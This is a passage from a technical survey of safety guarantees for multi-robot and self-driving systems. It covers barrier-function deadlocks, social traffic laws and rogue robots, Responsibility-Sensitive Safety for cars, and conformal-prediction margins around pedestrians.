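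Their remedy lets the filter run until a robot detects a deadlock. The robots then circle each other, staying exactly the safety distance apart, until they have swapped sides, and their ordinary controllers take them to their goals. Grover and colleagues proved that two or three robots following this procedure stay safe, never deadlock again and reach their goals. They simulated both cases and tested the method on Khepera IV robots. The real robots deadlocked only if they started perfectly aligned, which was hard to arrange, so the tests began from a simulated deadlock. The manoeuvre also needs room to turn. In the single lane, one robot would have to back out, and the filter cannot decide which.

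In *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent the standoff. An earlier method always kept robots away from the alignment that causes it, so they took detours even when no other robot was near. In the new method, each robot calculates a risk score from how close it is to breaking its barrier conditions. As the score rises, the robot gives increasing weight to a rotated version of its task, so that the pull towards the goal no longer lines up with the push from the neighbour.

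In a simulation with four robots, the robots got stuck after about 70 time steps when using the plain filter. The new method brought all four to their goals, and sooner than the earlier method did. Zhang and colleagues ran ten trials for each team size, up to 12 robots, and found that after 500 steps their robots were closer to their goals on average. Four real robots also swapped places around a fifth, which stood still in the middle. The accompanying proof shows that no robot comes to rest in the wrong place, but it doesn't show that every robot reaches its goal, since one could keep moving forever without getting there.

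### Who gives way?

When the two robots in the corridor are 5 metres apart, they can safely approach each other at a combined speed of up to 4 metres per second. They can split this limit equally, or one can move at 3 metres per second and the other at 1. They are in danger only if their speeds add up to more than 4, which could happen if each moves at 3 because it assumes the other will move at 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each member of a pair a responsibility weight between 0 and 1, and the two weights must add up to 1.

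Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, let the robots decide by auction who is responsible for each safety constraint. For each pair at risk, both robots calculate how far they would have to depart from their planned acceleration to satisfy the constraint. They exchange these figures as bids, and the lower bidder takes responsibility. A robot that would have to exceed its maximum acceleration bids infinity, and if both do, both must act. Each robot has a limit on how many neighbours it can be responsible for, so in a crowd it handles fewer constraints and is less likely to face a conflict.

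The researchers simulated scenes with 3, 8 and 20 agents in a space 6 metres square, each with a safety zone of radius 0.4 metres, and report that the agents kept the required separation. Three scenes are weak evidence, and the method makes favourable assumptions about neighbours. Each agent assumes that neighbours it can communicate with will accelerate away as hard as it does, and that all others will hold their course.

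The first of these assumptions fits badly with the auction. The winner may plan to do half the work and expect the loser to do the rest, even though the auction has just released the loser from doing it. A separate rule requires robots to keep enforcing the constraint with neighbours that are dangerously close, which should prevent some of these cases. Neither assumption covers a neighbour that turns towards the robot.

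### Robots that join and leave

A certificate for a fixed team may fail when a new robot arrives, because it can put the team in a state from which no action satisfies every constraint. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) therefore weakens the guarantee so that robots may leave the safe set for a while but must return to it.

In one method, each agent has a number that is zero when the agent is safe and rises with the size of its safety violation. One agent's number may rise as long as the total for the network falls. For example, a safely spaced car might have to drop back too close to the car behind so that the car in front can get out of danger. The agents plan several steps ahead together, looking for the actions with the least total violation.

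When an agent asks to join or leave, the others calculate what would happen. They accept the request if the network can recover and no agent's temporary violation will exceed the limit that agent sets for itself.

Ohnemus and colleagues simulated lines of 5 and 40 cars. Two of the cars started in contact with the cars ahead, and a deliberately bad controller told every car to accelerate at twice its physical limit. Both lines recovered safe spacing. They then tested up to four miniature race cars, which had to stay between 0.8 and 1.4 metres apart. A fourth car approached the back of a three-car line at high speed and joined shortly before it would have hit the last car. Later the lead car left, drove round and joined at the back in the same way. Each time, the cars briefly broke their distance and speed limits but recovered without colliding.

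The researchers switched off the admission check to test extreme cases. They report that both of the check's conditions would have held, but they did not enforce one of the assumptions behind it. The experiment therefore supports the recovery method more than the complete procedure. All the cars also ran the same software and shared their plans, which a car from another manufacturer might not do.

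### Training robots to need the filter less

A safety filter for a whole team has to handle a constraint for every pair of robots, and it needs every robot's state and proposed action as input. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that filtering took 16.9 milliseconds per decision for 20 robots, a third of the time available. They therefore use the filter only during training, to produce a policy that doesn't need it.

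In one comparison, robots trained by a standard method collided in 98.3% of test runs when the filter was simply removed after training. The filter had corrected every dangerous action during training, so the robots had never experienced the consequences. They had also never been in a near-collision, so they had not learned how to get out of one.

Gadipudi and colleagues make two changes. The policy learns only from the corrected actions that the robots carried out. In addition, the training program generates artificial near-collisions, runs the filter on each, and trains the policy to imitate the filter's outputs, so no real or simulated robot has to be put in danger.

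They also proved that small errors of imitation do not build up. If robots that control their speed directly never break the barrier condition by more than ν, then h never falls below −ν/α. In the corridor, where α is 1, robots that approach each other at most 0.2 metres per second too fast will stay at least 0.8 metres apart. They bounded the probability of a collision too, provided that the invented situations cover those the robots meet in use. For robots with momentum, the bound can use up most of the safety margin, so the researchers rely on tests instead.

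Robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs with one or three robots. By the rule of three, the collision rate for that mix of tests was below about 0.17% per run. An earlier method, CBF-RL, instead penalised robots in training for getting close to a constraint. In the hardest of these tests, with four obstacles and three robots that had momentum, robots trained with CBF-RL collided in 44% of runs, and only 11% of robots reached their goals.

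Gadipudi and colleagues then took policies trained with three robots and ran them on larger teams without retraining. Teams of up to eight robots had no collisions, but in random layouts with twenty robots, 3.3% of runs had a collision. Each robot needed 0.6 milliseconds per decision regardless of team size. In 17 of 18 flights with up to five small drones, every drone reached its goal without touching anything.

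One collision in 30 runs would be far too many in a hospital. A policy like this seems more useful combined with a filter than in place of one, since a filter that rarely has to intervene disturbs the robots less. All the robots in these tests used the same policy, so the results do not show how it would perform around agents that use a different one.

### What worst-case safety costs

Guaranteeing safety against anything another robot might do can prevent a robot from finishing its task, even when the other robot is standing still. Suppose a robot that can move at 3 metres per second is parked outside the ward door. The worst-case filter limits the medicine robot's speed to h − 3, so it has to stop 4 metres away in case the parked robot drives at it. If the medicine has to get within 2 metres of the door, the robot can't deliver it. A filter based on the assumption that the parked robot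 will stay parked lets the medicine robot approach to just over 1 metre, but gives no protection if that assumption is wrong.

A barrier function slows robots down even when they cooperate. Two robots able to approach each other at 6 metres per second would otherwise need about 0.6 seconds to narrow a gap from 5 metres to 1.5. A barrier function with α equal to 1 increases this to 2.1 seconds. Raising α to 3 reduces the time to 0.8 seconds but leaves less time to correct an error near the boundary. Wang and colleagues observe that a team with a separate collision-avoidance controller spends more of its time avoiding collisions as the space gets more crowded.

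Oh and colleagues built a safety filter to assist human drivers in a racing simulator. They chose not to treat the other cars as adversaries, because a filter that guarded against every possible swerve would forbid driving side by side, which would make overtaking impossible.

The researchers tested the filter on 83 people, of whom 29 drove with a barrier-style filter, 29 with a last-resort filter and 25 with no help. The barrier-style filter was active 30.3% of the time, against 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its changes to the steering and pedals were smaller, averaging 0.184 against 0.305 on the researchers' scale. Drivers with the barrier-style filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer collisions than unassisted drivers, but that difference was not statistically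 significant, and the researchers suggest leaving out hostile rivals was one reason.

A filter's designers can recover some of the lost speed by restricting what the other agents may do. If no robot near the ward door may exceed 0.5 metres per second, the medicine robot can come within 1.5 metres of the parked one instead of 4, and needs to reverse at only 0.5 metres per second to stay safe. The hospital must then ensure that every manufacturer's robots obey the limit.

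## What can be guaranteed if everyone follows shared rules?

The speed limit near the ward door is an example of a social law. Designers set such laws in advance to restrict what all agents may do, so that each agent can plan on the others obeying them.

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) developed this idea for mobile robots. Stanford University was planning a building with about 100 of them, which different members of a department would program. In principle, one programmer could write the software for all the robots, but nobody would control all of them, and the programmer would have to revise everything whenever a robot arrived or left. The robots could also settle each conflict as it arose, by negotiating or by asking a central controller. With so many robots, requests might overload the controller, or the robots might have to negotiate at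 every step.

A rule that everyone keeps to the right, by contrast, prevents all head-on collisions without a single programmer and without any negotiation.

### Traffic laws for a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz modelled a warehouse as an n-by-n grid, where n is even. At each time step, every robot either stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring point, and robots collide if they are at the same point. Robots receive new destinations at random times. Starting again after a stop takes extra time and energy.

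Traffic Law 1 is for robots that have no sensors. All the robots must keep moving along one fixed loop that visits every point on the grid. The loop runs left along the top row, right along the next row, and so on down the grid, then back up the rightmost column. Since every robot moves one point along the loop at each step, robots that start at different points never collide. Each robot also reaches any destination within about n² steps. The law is very inefficient, though. On a 48 by 48 grid, a robot whose destination is the point just behind it needs 2,303 moves to reach it.

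Traffic Law 2 is for robots that can detect others one step away. A simple rule, such as giving way to robots from the right, would not be enough. If four robots reached a crossing together, each would wait for the one on its right, and none would ever move.

Shoham and Tennenholtz instead lay a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original grid. With m robots, the streets enclose blocks 2m points wide. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and if robots arrive at the same time, the one travelling along a column goes first. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it enters the block containing its destination.

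Inside a block, every robot follows the bottom row to the far corner, waiting on the way for the robots ahead to clear. It may then choose its own route through the interior, but must reach the exit corner in exactly 4m − 2 moves. This is the shortest possible distance, so every move must bring it one step closer to the exit. A robot that set off earlier is therefore always closer to the exit than one that set off later, so the two can never be at the same point.

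Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that robots obeying this law never collide, and that a trip that would take a lone robot t time units takes at most t + 2n, plus a term that becomes negligible compared with n as the grid grows. A trip of n steps therefore takes at most about three times as long as it would alone. Robots travelling to distant goals use hardly any extra energy because they can switch off while they wait.

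These results hold when there are few robots relative to the grid's width. For more crowded grids, Shoham and Tennenholtz give another law, under which robots circulate through the whole grid and reach any destination within 4n time units. They also found that robots can skip the long wait inside each block if they lose little time when restarting. They suggest that building such robots might improve coordination more than a sophisticated communication scheme would.

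### Finding a useful law

Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand and also asked whether a program could find them. They define a social law as a list of pairs (a, φ), each banning action a in every state where φ is true. Designers name the states that matter, such as being at the pharmacy or at the ward. A law is useful if an agent can get from any of these states to any other state on the list by a plan that the law permits and that works whatever permitted actions the other agents take.

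Each ban makes the other agents easier to plan around, but it may also remove an action that somebody needs.

Finding a useful law is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved NP-completeness by describing agents for which an action works only if the law bans its opposite. Deciding what to ban is then as hard as 3-SAT, a standard problem of choosing which statements are true and which are false so that every condition in a list is met.

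This difficulty is less of an obstacle because designers have to solve the problem only once, before the robots start work. Some versions are also easy, including those where an agent's state divides into a few separate parts, such as its location and arm position, and only a few laws affect each part. A law about shutting windows, for instance, does not affect how a robot steers.

In another version, only a few actions and laws can change any given state. The problem can then be solved in polynomial time if three more conditions hold: only a fixed number of states matter, the plans between them always pass through the same sequence of states, and the plans are very short. If any one of these three fails, the problem is NP-complete again.

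### Robots that break the law

Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every robot obeys, and left open how much damage a rogue could do. Southey tested this in simulation in *An Analysis of Social Laws in the Presence of Rogue Agents*. Eight robots followed a slightly modified version of Traffic Law 2 on a 48 by 48 grid for 10 million time steps, and Southey added one rogue at a time.

| Rogue | What it does | Mean destinations reached | Mean collisions |
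|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63,402 | 0 |
| Chaotic | Moves at random | 63,329 | 6,022 |
| Corpse | Obeys the law, but is frozen half the time | 60,712 | 0 |
| Anarchist | Parks in a junction | 1 | 0 |
| Stalker | Chases other robots and rams them | 63,292 | 12,063 |
| Cutthroat | Takes the shortest path, whoever is in the way | 63,300 | 2,004 |
| Gentleman | Takes the shortest path, but avoids other robots | 63,377 | 0 |

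The Anarchist caused the most disruption. Within 300 steps, every other robot had tried to pass through its junction and was stuck there. None of them collided, so the safety property held throughout, but the liveness property failed almost completely. An obedient robot that broke down permanently in the same junction would block it just as well.

The destination figures understate how harmful the Chaotic and the Stalker are. In the simulation, robots that collide pass through each other and carry on, whereas real robots might be disabled by the first of their 6,000 collisions.

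The Gentleman poses a different problem because it benefits from the law without obeying it. It detects robots within two points, works out where the law allows each to go next, and avoids those points. If no move is safe, it waits, which is safe because law-abiding robots never enter an occupied point. It reached 313,870 destinations, about five times as many as the robots that obeyed, and had no collisions even in runs of a billion steps. This was possible only because the other robots obeyed a law that made them predictable.

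The Gentleman's results also show how much the law lengthens journeys. Law-abiding robots travelled about 129 steps per destination, while the shortest routes averaged about 31. This does not contradict the theorems, which concern large grids and distant goals, but terms that are negligible at that scale can dominate in a space 48 points wide.

Southey suggests letting a robot leave its route for a while if it has waited longer than the law could ever require, predicting the others' moves as the Gentleman does. This would get robots past a parked rogue, but most of the guarantees no longer hold while robots are ignoring the law.

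### Laws worth obeying

If each robot has a different owner, an owner may program their robot to break a law that reduces its deliveries. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, therefore looks for laws that are worth obeying. The analysis covers encounters between two agents that each judge an action by its worst possible result. A law is useful if each agent has a permitted action that guarantees it at least a required payoff. A useful law is stable if neither agent can guarantee itself more by breaking it while the other obeys.

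Suppose the medicine and laundry robots share a lift. If both wait their turn, each makes 10 deliveries an hour. If one pushes in, it makes 14 and the other makes 4. If both push in, each makes 6. The hospital wants at least 10 an hour from each, and it can guarantee this only by banning both from pushing in. But no law that meets this target is stable, because a robot can raise its own deliveries to 14 by breaking the ban while the other obeys it.

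Tennenholtz proved that some encounters have no stable law, and that finding one is intractable in general. But a law that leaves agents some choice can be stable where a fixed assignment is not. Suppose a hospital has two corridors, and a guard robot does better when it shares a corridor with a visitor's robot, while the visitor's robot does better when they are apart. Whichever corridors the hospital assigns them, one robot would gain by switching. If the hospital lets each use either corridor, and both can accept the worst outcome, neither has any reason to break the rule.

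Traffic Law 2 is probably not stable, although Southey measured average results and Tennenholtz's definition is about guaranteed ones. An owner who saw the Gentleman's figures would be tempted to copy it. Designers can make waiting at the lift the better choice by penalising robots that push in, if the penalty is equivalent to losing more than 4 deliveries an hour. Somebody then has to watch for violations and punish them, which brings back some of the central control that social laws were meant to avoid.

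### Rules for following another car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of rules for cars that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. It starts from five principles:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
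- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

For example, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to stop.

Nobody can prove that a program satisfies principles as vague as these, so RSS translates them into formulas. The simplest is for one car following another in a single lane. The rear car must keep a distance of at least

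d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car may take to respond. During that time it may accelerate by at most a. It must then brake by at least b, and it assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B, which is larger than b.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The rear car covers up to 6.1 metres before it responds, and may speed up to 20.6 metres per second in that time. It then needs 53 metres to stop. The front car can stop in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 6.1 + 53 − 25, or about 34 metres.

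If the response time is 1 second, the rear car covers 21 metres before braking and 60.5 metres afterwards, and the safe distance rises to about 56 metres. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the model for cars that hand some of their computing to outside services. Any delay in getting an answer adds to the response time, ρ, and so increases the safe distance.

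The proof covers the worst case the rules allow, in which the front car brakes at B while the rear car accelerates for the whole response time and then brakes at only b. The front car always slows down more sharply, so once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap may grow at first, but once it starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking. It is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, and a starting gap larger than d leaves some space at both moments.

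This covers a single episode of braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to a whole journey by induction. While the gap is larger than d, the rear car may drive as it likes within its limits. Once the gap falls to d, it must respond as described until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. A collision cannot happen while the gap is safe or during the braking, so it never happens.

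A similar formula gives the safe distance between cars side by side. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both front to back and side to side. If one came up behind the other, the rear car must brake. If they were already side by side and drifted toward each other, both must stop drifting.

### How the proof relies on others

Hasuo describes each RSS rule as a condition that a car can check from current positions and speeds, paired with a response to carry out when the condition is about to fail. The response must keep the car from colliding if it starts while the condition holds and the other cars behave responsibly. The response must also be responsible behaviour itself, so that proofs of the other cars' safety can rely on it.

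Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if every road user follows the rules, even where cars hide one another from view. Each car's safety depends on the others following the same rules, but the reasoning is not circular, because what a car must do at any moment depends only on what has already happened. If all the distances are safe at the start, and obeying the rules keeps the cars apart from one moment to the next, then a first collision can never occur.

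As Hasuo points out, the claim that the response is responsible cannot be a theorem in the strict sense, because the five principles are informal. The argument is easy for a car in a single lane, where only the principles about not hitting the car in front and avoiding crashes apply. For crossings and sudden cut-ins, someone has to define "recklessly" before the claim can be proved.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) gives a computer-checkable proof for the single-lane case, written in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The model lets each car choose any acceleration the rules allow, so the proof covers every controller that follows them. The invariant is that if both cars braked now, with the rear car braking at b and the front car at B, the rear car would stop no further along the road than the front car.

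Two cars that follow the shared rules provably never collide, whether they travel in the same direction or towards each other. The safe distance is also provably as short as possible, because with any smaller gap, some behaviour within the limits ends in a crash.

The researchers then translated controllers into Python. The proof still holds for the translated code if the computer's rounded numbers are treated as exact. For controllers without a proof, they generated monitors that compare each action with the verified model. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun to brake. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the correct response could still have prevented the crash that followed.

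Strauss and Mitsch left sideways movement for later work. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can drift left and then right without stopping, so the same proof does not apply to sideways movement. The machine-checked result therefore covers two cars in one lane, and the claim about all road users still rests on a proof checked by hand.

### Who chooses the numbers?

The safe distance is only as reliable as the value of B. Suppose the rear car keeps the 34-metre gap and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8. The front car then stops after 20 metres, and a rear car that brakes at 4 hits it because it needs 5 more metres to stop. In practice, the rear car can probably brake harder than its guaranteed minimum of 4, and at 5 it would stop in time. *ScenePilot* (2026), which uses a version of RSS to generate difficult tests for self-driving cars, describes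 the standard distances as intentionally conservative. This gives them some robustness beyond what the proof covers.

The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, goes part of the way towards the regulated values that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the minimum set of behaviours by other road users that a safety model must make assumptions about, such as how hard the car in front may brake. It does not set the values, so two manufacturers can still make different assumptions about how hard a car may brake.

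### Gaps between the rules

Each RSS rule applies to one kind of situation, such as following another car in a lane. Hasuo proves that a car never collides if at least one rule covers its situation at every moment, so the guarantee requires a complete list of rules. Real roads produce an enormous number of situations, and even the proof for a single lane took some care. Cai (2021), in *Safe and Interpretable Autonomous Systems Design*, makes the same criticism, calling RSS "very scenario dependent".

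Hasuo proposes using the rules in a last-resort safety filter, which takes over from the car's usual controller when the car is about to break the condition of the last rule that still covers it. In situations that no rule covers, the usual controller drives without a guarantee. The guarantee is therefore partial, but it covers more situations as researchers add rules, and rules already proved correct stay correct.

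Another approach is to divide the road network into basic patterns. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) argues that if cars drive safely in each type of situation, such as merging into a road with priority, then the whole system is safe. Its method combines the policies for each pattern into one driving policy. The designers still have to show that every place the car may go fits one of the patterns.

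### "Not to blame" and "safe"

RSS defines who causes a crash. Under its definition, a car that follows the rules is not responsible, though it can still hit someone. The UN's draft requirement for driving systems needs some definition of this kind.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it can keep driving at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, the car must stop. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is closer than that and is hit, the car is not responsible.

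With the values above, a car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour) needs 17.6 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It therefore hits someone who steps out 15 metres ahead, even if it responds perfectly. If it had slowed to 10 metres per second beforehand, it would have stopped in about 10 metres. Many human drivers would slow down if they saw a child at the kerb looking the wrong way. The rule about avoiding crashes does not require this, because it applies only once the situation is dangerous.

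Regulators could change the priorities or set lower speeds near crossings, and RSS already gives pedestrians priority on residential streets. However, somebody still has to decide which mistakes a car should be ready for, because that choice can't be derived mathematically.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it can also be unclear whom to blame for a collision. In another of their examples, a car on a highway follows a second car at a safe distance. The second car has been hiding a stationary car from view and swerves around it at the last moment, and the first car hits the stationary car. The first car followed the rules, since it was entitled to assume that the second would keep a safe distance from anything ahead. The second car broke the rules but was not in the collision.

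They could prevent this by requiring every driver to leave room for a hidden stationary car, but that would again mean treating every car ahead as if it were standing still.

Hasuo sees clear limits on responsibility as a benefit for manufacturers, who otherwise risk unexpected liability whenever one of their cars is in a crash. That gives them a reason to adopt the rules, but because the model came from a company that sells driving technology, there is also reason for someone else to check where the limits lie.

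### Contracts that also guarantee progress

Neither RSS nor the proofs about it show that any car reaches its destination. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) sets out to prove both safety and progress, using an assume-guarantee contract in which each agent promises to behave in a stated way as long as the others behave in a stated way. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) argues that such contracts also help to settle blame, because they state what each agent was supposed to do.

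In Cai and colleagues' model, cars move in steps on a grid of roads with traffic lights at the junctions. Each car chooses an intended action using ten rules ranked by importance. It prefers actions that satisfy the most important rules and, among those, the ones that satisfy as many as possible. This makes its choices easy to explain, but different cars' choices may still conflict.

The contract therefore also sets who decides first. Among cars going the same way on the same stretch of road, those further ahead decide before those behind, because human drivers mostly react to what is in front of them. Cars level with each other have equal priority.

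Every car must also keep a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. Two actions conflict if the cars would overlap, or if one car would end up so close behind another that its backup plan was no longer safe. If a lane change would cause such a conflict, the car has to send a request to the nearby cars it affects, and the cars compare token counts to decide which goes first. The car must not send a request if the lane change would be unsafe even with the other car braking as hard as possible.

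If every car keeps a safe backup plan at every step, no car ever collides, however heavy the traffic is. Progress, meaning that every car reaches its destination, is guaranteed only when traffic is "sparse", and the journal version, *Rules of the Road* (2023), keeps this limit. Some limit is needed because if four full streets form a loop around a block, and the cars at the end of each are waiting to enter the next, none of them can move without breaking a rule.

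Cai and colleagues tested the contract in simulation. Their assumptions are stronger than those of RSS, which requires only distances, speeds and agreed limits. They assume that all the cars belong to one class with known dynamics, and that each car can query the cars around it for their intentions and token counts. Human drivers cannot answer these queries, so the proof does not apply to a street with even one human-driven car.

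## What can be guaranteed from predictions of what others will do?

Pedestrians and human drivers do not commit to behaving in a specified way, but a program can learn from recordings of their movements to forecast where each person will be in a few seconds. The robot then plans a path that stays some margin away from every forecast position. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, determines how wide the margin has to be.

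### Setting the margin

Suppose the maker of the medicine robot has a program that forecasts where a person in the corridor will be one second later. The maker tests it on 99 recorded encounters that were not used to train it, and measures the distance between the forecast and the person's actual position in each. The maker then sorts the 99 errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 0.4 metres, the next error will be at most 0.4 metres with a probability of at least 95%.

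The proof only involves counting. If nothing distinguishes the new encounter from the 99 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are ranked by size. It exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error only if it is among the five largest of the 100, which has a 5% chance.

With k recordings and a permitted failure probability δ, the margin is the pth smallest error, where p is (k + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. If p exceeds k, there are too few recordings for a finite margin.

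The 95% guarantee holds however the forecasts are made, although a bad forecasting program makes larger errors and so gets a wider margin. The proof requires the past and future errors to be exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. Errors from independent encounters under the same conditions meet this requirement, but errors recorded on a quiet ward may not be exchangeable with errors in the emergency department.

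### Planning several steps ahead

One way to guarantee that a robot keeps its distance for a whole journey is to divide the permitted failure probability among the steps, since the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' individual chances of failing. If a robot plans 20 steps and may fail 5% of the time, each step is allowed a 0.25% chance of failure. The formula then needs at least 399 recordings. With exactly 399, the margin at each step is the largest error recorded there, so one person who suddenly broke into a run can determine the margin the robot keeps from everyone.

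Nineteen recordings are enough if the designer takes only the largest forecast error across all steps from each one. But the same wide margin then applies to every step, including the very next step, where forecasts are most accurate.

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) divided the failure probability among the steps. Their robot plans a path, carries out only the first action, then observes everyone again and replans. They proved that if the planner can always find a path outside the margins, the robot has at least the chosen probability of keeping its distance throughout.

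They tested the margins on simulated groups of three pedestrians, using 2,000 recordings to train the forecasting program, 2,000 to set the margins and 500 for testing. They allowed a 5% failure rate over 20 steps, and the pedestrians stayed within the margins in 498 of the 500 recordings. This failure rate of 0.4% suggests that the margins were wider than necessary, which can happen because adding up the failure probabilities for each step counts a recording with several misses more than once.

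In a second test, a simulated car crossed a junction with four pedestrians and broke its safety distance in 1 of 100 runs. This supports the theorem less than it seems to. Each run lasted 60 steps, but the researchers had too few recordings and divided the allowed 5% risk of failure by 30 instead of 60, so the risk adds up to 10% over a full run. They also used the smallest of the margins calculated for different times, and let the planner reduce a margin when it would otherwise have found no solution.

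### When the plan changes the behaviour

The pedestrians in these tests followed recorded paths regardless of how the robot moved. The theorem also assumes that the robot's actions don't change how others behave. Lindemann and colleagues think this assumption approximately holds for a car that drives cautiously enough not to disturb anyone.

Suppose, though, that a developer records pedestrians around a slow car, calculates a narrow margin, and uses it to drive faster. People who would have walked in front of the slow car now hesitate or jump back. The old errors and the new ones are no longer exchangeable, so the proof does not apply. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The margin determines the plan, the plan changes how pedestrians behave, and their behaviour determines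 the margin. New recordings don't solve it, because they lead to a new margin and therefore a new plan.

A designer could widen the margin until it holds for every pattern of behaviour within a stated distance of the recorded one. Lindemann and colleagues suggest this, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses such a method for changes in traffic density, visibility, social norms and the ways agents affect each other. But someone has to specify how far behaviour might shift, and recordings from before the shift cannot establish that distance.

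### Margins for people who react

*SPARC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) predicts a pedestrian's next movement from the state of both the pedestrian and the car, so it can learn how people react to the car, such as whether they back away when it is moving fast. A control barrier function then keeps the car away from the region where the pedestrian is predicted to be for a tenth of a second, and the cycle repeats.

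This assumes that a pedestrian's reaction depends only on the car's current speed and the current positions of both. Someone who has lost patience after waiting for three cars would violate that assumption. Exchangeability is also still a problem, because the recordings came from simulated cars that held a constant speed, whereas a car running SPARC slows down for pedestrians. It therefore spends more time moving slowly near people than the recorded cars did. If the forecasts are worse in those situations, the margin is too narrow.

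In simulation, cars that ignored the pedestrian had a collision in 11.2% of runs. A barrier function that used the forecast without a margin reduced this only to 10.8%. With a margin set for a 15% failure probability, SPARC reduced it to 1.6%. But the guarantee covers only one step, and with a 15% risk at each step, it guarantees nothing over a run of 100 steps. The cars may have done much better than the guarantee because the researchers set the margin from the largest error in each recording, which makes it wider than a single step needs.

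Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, instead repeat the calibration. They record how everyone behaves, calculate a margin and run the robot with it, then repeat these steps until the margin stops changing. The recordings then match the behaviour that the plan produces, so the guarantee applies. They prove that the margin converges if each change in it leads to a smaller change in the next one.

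In their simulations, ignoring reactions could make the margins too wide or too narrow. With two vehicles, calibrating once gave a margin so wide that the vehicles sometimes deadlocked. None collided, but only 90.5% of runs succeeded. Repeated calibration, with the forecasting program retrained each time, raised the success rate to 97%, although 1.5% of runs ended in a collision. With three vehicles that all used margins, calibrating once gave margins that were much too narrow, and 40.4% of positions fell outside the forecast regions, against a target of 10%. Repeated calibration with retraining reduced that share to 7.1%, with no collisions. Without retraining, the margins settled but began to change again when the researchers continued calibrating.

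Until the margin settles, there is no guarantee, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a hospital. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore provide one for every round. They start with a margin that the designer already knows to be safe, and limit how fast it can shrink. Suppose that changing the margin by 1 metre changes the robot's plan enough to move a pedestrian by at most κ metres. If the latest recordings call for a margin q, the new margin r has to satisfy

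r ≥ q + κ|r − r_old|.

For example, suppose the old margin is 2 metres, q is 1 metre and κ is 0.5. The smallest permitted r is then about 1.33 metres. Narrowing the margin by 0.67 metres might move the pedestrian by 0.33 metres, and the new margin covers that movement as well as q.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, this method's margin shrank to about 0.78 metres while the pedestrian stayed inside the forecast region as often as the 90% target required. Methods that calibrated only once used margins of about 0.54 metres, and the pedestrian almost never stayed inside the region. Leaving it did not necessarily lead to a collision, because the simulated pedestrian always moved away from the car.

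The method depends on κ. Real pedestrians often make yes-or-no decisions, and a slightly slower car can lead someone at the kerb to cross, changing their path by several metres. A small κ cannot describe this reaction. Designers can estimate the strength of the reaction from data, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

### The freezing robot

All these methods need a path outside the margins, and in a crowd there may not be one. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, named this the freezing robot problem. Once a scene is complicated enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

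One cause is that uncertainty about where a person will be grows over time. If their sideways speed could be up to 0.5 metres per second in either direction, the region where they might be is 1 metre wide after one second and 4 metres wide after four. Two or three such regions fill a corridor.

Better forecasts of each person would shrink the regions, and many researchers have tried to produce them. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that robots would still freeze even if every individual forecast were perfect. Suppose three friends walk towards a robot side by side, with gaps too narrow for it to fit through. A program that forecasts each friend's path without considering the robot will predict that they stay side by side, which is what they would do if the robot weren't there. The program therefore finds no way through, even though the friends would move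 apart to let the robot pass.

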